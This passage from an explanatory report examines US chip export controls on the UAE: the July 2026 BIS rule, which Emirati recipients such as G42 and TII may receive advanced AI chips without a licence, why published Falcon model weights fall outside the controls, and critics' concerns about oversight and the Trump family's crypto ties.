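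Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that the advantage would last because switching to a Chinese cloud would be expensive once Emirati ministries and companies had built their software on an American one. CSIS was sceptical, because a company as rich as G42 can hire engineers to move its systems. G42 was already buying chips from several American suppliers and wanted its software to run on all of them.

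Washington's bargaining power depended largely on whether China could have supplied the UAE instead. Huawei was trying to do so, and used delays in American licensing to portray the United States as unreliable. But China could not make advanced chips in large numbers, partly because of US controls on chipmaking equipment. This suggests that the UAE had few alternatives, and that Washington could have demanded stronger safeguards without much risk of losing the business. Supporters of the deal can answer that this advantage may be temporary. Chavez warns that China's chips and cloud services are improving quickly enough to narrow the opportunity for American deals.

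Critics focus on oversight. The conditions on G42's chips were secret, so outsiders could not judge whether those conditions would stop a Chinese customer from renting computing power through an intermediary. Even Soliman, who supports the sales, wanted the Commerce Department to publish the conditions. Just Security also raises the risk of physical attack. Data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among Iran's first targets in the 2026 war, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

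Critics also suspect that private money influenced the decisions. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm founded by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, the Trumps' companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million. G42's general counsel and Xiao later joined World Liberty's board.

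The Democrats list ten decisions in the UAE's favour after the investment, including the end of the Diffusion Rule and the November approval. They say that these "raise the possibility" of payment for policy, which fairly describes the evidence. The timing is suspicious, and the man who bought the stake also chaired the company that received the chips, but their report does not document an exchange. The Biden administration had approved chips for Microsoft's UAE facility before the investment, and repealing the Diffusion Rule also freed many other countries from caps. The payments may have affected how much the UAE got and how little Washington asked for in return, even if some sales would have gone ahead anyway.

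The dispute has since moved to Congress, where some members of both parties want tighter chip controls. In November 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass several bills to impose them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wanted such controls in the annual defence bill. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) quotes an analyst's warning that Congress has "limited direct power here", because the executive branch decides on export licences.

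## What the chip rules mean for TII and its published models

On 10 July 2026 BIS eased its export rules for the UAE. It moved the country into a favoured group but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with exemptions for a short list of recipients that does not name TII. Press reports described AI chips as licence-free for the UAE, which is wrong for most Emirati organisations.

### What changed in July 2026

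US export rules sort countries into groups. The UAE had been in D:3, which covers countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which covers those that raise concerns about missiles. BIS moved it from both groups to A:5, which includes NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

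The move to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, because BIS does not enforce it for countries in that group. BIS therefore included a special provision for the UAE in the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. According to the law firm Covington, BIS relies on a worldwide licence requirement left over from Biden's Diffusion Rule for the most powerful chips. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but had not formally repealed it as of July 2026.

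A seller can skip the licence only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on BIS's list. The ultimate consignee is the organisation abroad that takes delivery. The list works as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, and agencies' contractors and grantees |
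| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications |
| Everyone else | No | Can apply to join the list |

The agencies and the American companies can also receive many other sensitive goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. G42 and Core42 cannot.

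Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) concludes that an Emirati organisation outside the list gains nothing from the reclassification. That is right about chips, but when BIS removed the UAE from its old groups, it also lifted restrictions on supporting missile and drone programmes anywhere in the country. TII has centres for propulsion and robotics, so it may benefit from that change even if its language-model team does not.

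### Is TII a government agency?

Neither BIS nor TII appears to have said publicly how the list applies to TII, so any answer is an inference from the text.

TII could arguably count as part of an agency, because it describes itself as part of ATRC, a government council. If BIS treated the two as one body, and ATRC qualified as an agency, companies could ship chips to TII without a licence.

The case against is stronger, because TII is a limited liability company, almost certainly owned by ATRC, and BIS expressly left out state-owned corporations. Even if a limited liability company is not strictly a corporation, BIS could still exclude TII as a grantee or contractor because it depends on ATRC for money.

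*§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an older regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, contains an exception for shipments to governments. The exception counts government-owned corporations as agencies of the US government, but its definition of an allied government's agency does not mention them. This is only a rough analogy, because the UAE is not one of the allied governments in that exception.

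A second obstacle is that ATRC belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not the federal government. BIS approved "government agencies of the UAE", but its only example, the defence ministry and armed forces, is federal. It did not say whether the phrase includes the emirates' own bodies.

Definitions elsewhere in the regulations give mixed evidence on whether TII counts as a government body. The exception for shipments to governments covers agencies of a "national government". For encryption exports, BIS's *Government end users* includes regional and local bodies and governmental research institutions, which would fit TII well. But the encryption rules use this category partly to identify sensitive buyers, so it is a poor guide to who should receive a privilege.

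TII would probably not qualify under either reading of "UAE". If the term includes the emirates, ATRC is probably an approved agency, but TII is an excluded state-owned company. If it means only the federation, TII may avoid the exclusion, but ATRC is not an approved agency and so has no approval that TII could share. TII qualifies only if BIS reads "UAE" broadly and also disregards TII's separate legal form. A cautious exporter would ask BIS or apply for a licence.

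### TII's routes to computing power

ATRC could try to buy chips on TII's behalf, but every end user must be on the list, not just the purchaser, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. BIS defines an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. TII's researchers would almost certainly meet that definition if they ran the cluster.

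ATRC would have a better case if it kept the chips in its own data centre, ran them with its own staff and gave TII access as one of several users. It would still have to show that an emirate's council counts as an agency of the UAE. It also could not transfer the chips to TII later without a licence, because the licence requirement applies to transfers within the country.

Renting chips is easier, and TII has done it before. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle can all bring chips into the UAE without a licence, and G42 and Core42 can do so until April 2027. The rule does not state whether cloud customers count as end users, but they probably don't need to be on the list. They never receive the chips, and the approvals would be of little use to cloud companies if every customer had to be listed.

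TII could also rent chips in another country, where the US licence requirement for the UAE would not apply. BIS's main warning about such services concerns training models for organisations from China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, and TII is not one of these. The drawback, as in 2023, is that TII would depend on the chips' owner.

If TII wants its own chips, it can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must then notify the applicant within five days. BIS says it will consider US security interests and the applicant's compliance record. Applying might also settle whether TII already counts as a government agency.

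It helps TII that no one appears to have accused it of diversion, but it has little public record of securing a large cluster of its own, and its work on directed energy and propulsion might raise questions. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects US officials to judge new applicants by the security measures that Emirati companies adopted for earlier approvals. TII might therefore need protections similar to G42's.

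The remaining route is an ordinary export licence. BIS's policy since 2023 has been to approve most such applications for countries like the UAE, but G42 did not get approval until November 2025. BIS has promised favourable treatment to MGX but not to TII. Buying weaker hardware might not avoid the need for a licence, because BIS also kept the requirement for a class of less powerful AI chips.

### Why the models themselves can travel freely

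US export rules cover hardware, software and technical information, and they apply to some items made abroad. They exclude unclassified software and technology that someone has made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting it on a public website qualifies. The exclusion doesn't cover some encryption software and files for making guns.

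Falcon's weights seem to qualify for the exclusion. Falcon 40B is the clearest case because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. Falcon 180B is less clear because its licence limits hosted services, but restricting a service is different from restricting the circulation of copies, so the exclusion probably still applies.

BIS has tried once to control model weights directly. The Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. Falcon fell outside the rule on both counts, because TII published the weights and its largest training run used about one twenty-sixth of the threshold amount of computation.

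That control is now dormant. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule.

Anyone abroad, including a Chinese company, can download Falcon without a US licence, but publishing the model gives TII no right to import the chips for its successor. The exclusion for published models would also not protect the closed models that Al Bannai planned to train on private data, although the United States does not currently enforce a specific control on such weights.

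A future administration could narrow the definition of "published" or require licences for powerful open models, on the grounds that China's military can download them too. A threshold of 10^26 operations would still exempt every Falcon model so far. A new rule could not recall the copies people already have, and it would do little to deny China good open models as long as the best ones are Chinese.

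### Did scarce chips keep Falcon small?

TII's largest training runs shrank sharply in 2024, soon after the licence requirement was extended to the UAE, but the timing alone doesn't show that export controls were the cause.

The 35,000 Blackwell chips approved for G42 give a sense of how quickly TII could repeat Falcon 180B's training with more hardware. Assume that each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and that the run achieves 40% of that speed:

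35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

3.8 × 10^24 ÷ 3.5 × 10^19 ≈ 109,000 seconds, or about 30 hours

At 20% of full speed, which may be more realistic because it is hard to keep so many chips busy on one model of this size, the run would take two and a half days. The estimate leaves out experiments and failed runs. It would be more practical to use about 1,500 of the chips, 4% of the total, for a month. At the 40% rate, all 35,000 chips could reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

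TII's largest training runs are therefore small compared with what the US has already approved for G42. But TII did not need chips in the UAE to train Falcon, since it could rent them from Amazon. By May 2025, six months before the Commerce Department approved G42's purchase, TII had completed a run almost as large as Falcon 180B's.

TII also trained that model, the Falcon-H1 flagship, on far more text per parameter than it used for Falcon 180B. A lab that wanted the most capable model from a fixed amount of computation would normally train a larger model on less text, so the choice supports Hacid's explanation that TII wanted models that could run on modest hardware.

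TII's choice of rented, lower-memory chips in 2023 showed that cost and ordinary shortages also mattered. MBZUAI has since released the much larger K2 Horizon under the same national restrictions, so those rules did not rule out large models in Abu Dhabi.

Still, a laboratory short of chips might give the same explanation as Hacid. The GPT-4o rival that Al Bannai was working on in 2024 has not appeared among TII's main releases. The reason could be a shortage of chips, money or staff, or a change of plan. TII does not appear to have published its computing budget or any refused licence application, either of which would help show whether chips were the cause.

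Export controls probably did not determine the size of the models TII released. They more plausibly explain why TII has not built a model much larger than Falcon 180B, though this is unproven.

### How secure is the new arrangement?

BIS can revise the July rule quickly because the rule is an administrative decision, not a treaty or an act of Congress. Critics of the rule have given a future administration several reasons to revise it.

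Just Security argues that the rule makes it easier for China to remotely use chips in the UAE, because the old limits on access came from export licences that no longer apply. It also warns that the US government will have less visibility and legal authority in protecting model weights from theft.

BIS kept some limits. Covington explains that suppliers may still need a licence if they know that chips will be used to train models for Chinese organisations, for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The critics are largely right on this point, because this restriction is much narrower than a ban on Chinese customers and a cloud provider may not know what a customer will eventually do with a model.

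G42's own monitoring could reduce the risk. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a system to let US policymakers check for forbidden access to its clusters. The July rule does not make that system a condition of G42's approval.

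Defenders of the rule emphasise the US-UAE alliance. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, dismissed some of the commentary as "inaccurate", and that the company said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security.

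The promise to MGX drew a separate objection. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

Scrutiny is likely to grow because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. A law tightening chip controls would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The same month, however, Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that Israel, the UAE and Qatar were deepening their cooperation with Washington. That cooperation does not by itself add any organisation to BIS's list.

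The nearest deadline is 6 April 2027, when G42's BIS approval expires. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners, but BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or creating a new company in the United States, but had not made a final decision.

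If G42 misses the deadline, it will need new approval from BIS to keep receiving chips without a licence. If it converts to an American company, TII could keep renting from it. After the deadline, every cloud provider on the list will be American unless BIS extends G42's approval or adds another Emirati company.
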